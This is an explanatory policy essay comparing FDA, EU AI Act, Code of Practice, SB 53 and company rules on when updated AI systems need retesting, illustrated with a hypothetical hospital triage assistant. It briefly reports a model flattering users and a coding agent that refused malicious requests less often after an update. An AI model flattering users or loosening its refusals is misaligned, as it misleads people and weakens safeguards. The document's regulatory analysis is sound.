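In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises in its discussion paper that a device can change through its prompts, retrieval methods, guardrails or underlying model. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists possible methods, including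 repeating benchmarks against preset thresholds and having clinicians review samples of real answers.

The FDA also raises the problem that a developer may change the model a device uses when the device maker hasn't decided to update it. One proposal is a voluntary programme in which model developers would give the FDA confidential information about their models. This could help the agency review a device without the model developer having to reveal trade secrets to the device maker. But the device maker would still need to rerun its own tests after a model change to find out whether its product still worked.

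The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's discussion paper sets no policy. Until the FDA sets one, manufacturers planning prompt updates have to work from guidance written mainly for retrained models.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

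*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that providers can avoid a new conformity assessment for changes they define in advance and document during the first one. But the Act doesn't specify how precise the definitions must be. "We will retrain the model on new scans" might be enough, or the provider might have to name the data sources, tests and margins. The paper also points out that EU medical-device law has no direct equivalent to these predefined changes, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two standards.

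Regulators have begun to agree on common principles for change plans. The US, Canadian and British agencies issued a joint set in 2023, and Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes newer guidance from an international forum of device regulators. That guidance covers software generally and assumes that planned changes will not alter the intended use. Each country's regulator would still have to authorise a plan before a manufacturer could rely on it there.

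### Rules for the largest general-purpose models

Developers of models such as Claude and GPT have more discretion. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to update their risk report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance because further training or new tools have made the model more capable.

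A signatory to the Code can skip some testing, including evaluation by outside experts, if it shows that a model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A lower score is a warning sign in a retention test, but it is reassuring here because the Code focuses on dangerous abilities. A model that had become worse at ordinary work could still qualify for lighter testing.

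California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest companies must also explain publicly how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Each company can therefore set its own threshold, which outsiders can see and criticise. The state doesn't have to approve the update before release.

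Companies also have their own frameworks for deciding when a model may have become dangerous. Early versions tied new tests to the amount of progress since the last ones. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute or after three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model.

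Triggers based on compute or time are easy to apply, and they limit how far a model can advance between assessments. But adding a sentence to an agent's instructions would not set off either one. Anthropic later promised to run broad evaluations whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, which covers such an edit. It made this promise in response to a fault in one product, and only the company decides whether an edit has passed.

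| Rules | What triggers new testing | Which tests | Who holds the test data | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Any change made under the plan | Those in the authorised plan | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, within the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Checks against the Act's requirements | Usually the provider | Provider or an independent body, depending on the product |
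| EU Code of Practice | A material change in the model's risks | Evaluations of severe, large-scale risks | Developer or outside evaluators | Developer |
| SB 53 | A modification that the developer considers substantial | Those in the developer's own framework | Developer | Developer |

### Three updates to one hospital assistant

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that reads patients' messages and marks the urgent ones for a nurse. It runs on a large model rented from another developer. Assume that the assistant counts as a medical device in the United States and a high-risk system in the EU. The seller considers three updates:

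| Update | FDA | EU AI Act | Code of Practice and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter instructions in the prompt | New submission if the change is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Don't apply to the seller's edit |
| A memory rule that the assistant writes after a nurse corrects it | Same test, but hard to describe in advance | Same test, but hard to document in advance | Don't apply to the seller's edit |
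| Fine-tuning on last year's messages | No new submission if it follows the plan | No new assessment if documented in advance | May apply if the model's developer does the training |

Fine-tuning is the largest technical change but the easiest to fit into a plan, because the seller knows in advance what data it will use and can promise that the new version will miss no more urgent messages than the margin allows. A plan wouldn't let the seller swap in any model it liked. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that authorisation does not give blanket permission for model replacement or autonomous learning.

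The prompt edit is harder to classify because the effect of deleting a single sentence depends on which sentence it is. Deleting a repeated greeting would probably change nothing important, but deleting "when in doubt, mark the message as urgent" could change which patients a nurse sees first. The seller might plan for edits that don't change the medical criteria, then test each one on the same set of urgent messages to check that the criteria haven't changed.

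The memory rule is the most difficult part because nobody knows its content when the seller writes the plan. A nurse might correct the assistant for flagging a harmless side effect of a drug, and the assistant might conclude that side effects can always wait. The seller could specify in advance which subjects a rule may cover and which tests it must pass, but a regulator might still find that too vague. If each hospital's assistant learned different rules, the seller would also have to explain to the FDA which local conditions justified the differences.

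### Which rules require retention

The FDA's guidance comes closest of these rules to requiring a retention set. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, so a serious decline could put a system in breach. But a system could lose some old abilities in an update while its overall accuracy remained acceptable, and the Act has no separate test for that.

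SB 53, the Code of Practice and the company frameworks focus on severe harm, so a chatbot that lost the ability to correct invoices after an update would still comply with all of them. The shop's agent falls outside most of these rules because it is not a medical device and probably not a high-risk system. The shop must still obey ordinary consumer and privacy law, which makes it responsible for a leaked address but doesn't require it to test for leaks before an update.

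### How strict the rules should be

The best argument for light rules is that faulty systems need quick repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within hours of recognising that the model was flattering users. If that repair had needed a regulator's approval, people would have kept using the faulty version until it was approved. Testing also takes time and money, and in simulations by Feng and colleagues, cautious policies held back many good updates.

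The case for strict rules is that small changes can have large effects. Adding saved strategies to one coding agent, without retraining it, cut its refusals of malicious requests by almost half. A rule that required testing only after retraining would have allowed that update without a test. Relying on monitoring instead would expose users to the fault before it was found, and detection can be slow. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to recognise that its servers were degrading Claude's answers.

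The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs. A better guide is what the system can do if the edit goes wrong, which regulators can know before anyone runs a test. An assistant that sorts urgent messages could run a short, fixed set of retention and safety cases after every edit, even a one-word edit, and a full audit whenever an edit touches the medical criteria. This would add little work per update once the cases existed, though the short set would miss rare faults.

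Emergency repairs need separate rules. Manufacturers should be able to immediately restore a version that has already passed the tests, as long as it still works with the current data and tools. The FDA already asks manufacturers whether their plan includes criteria for such a rollback. A new fix is riskier because it may introduce new faults. A regulator could allow the fix for a few days while the manufacturer completes the tests, and require a return to the last approved version if the fix fails.
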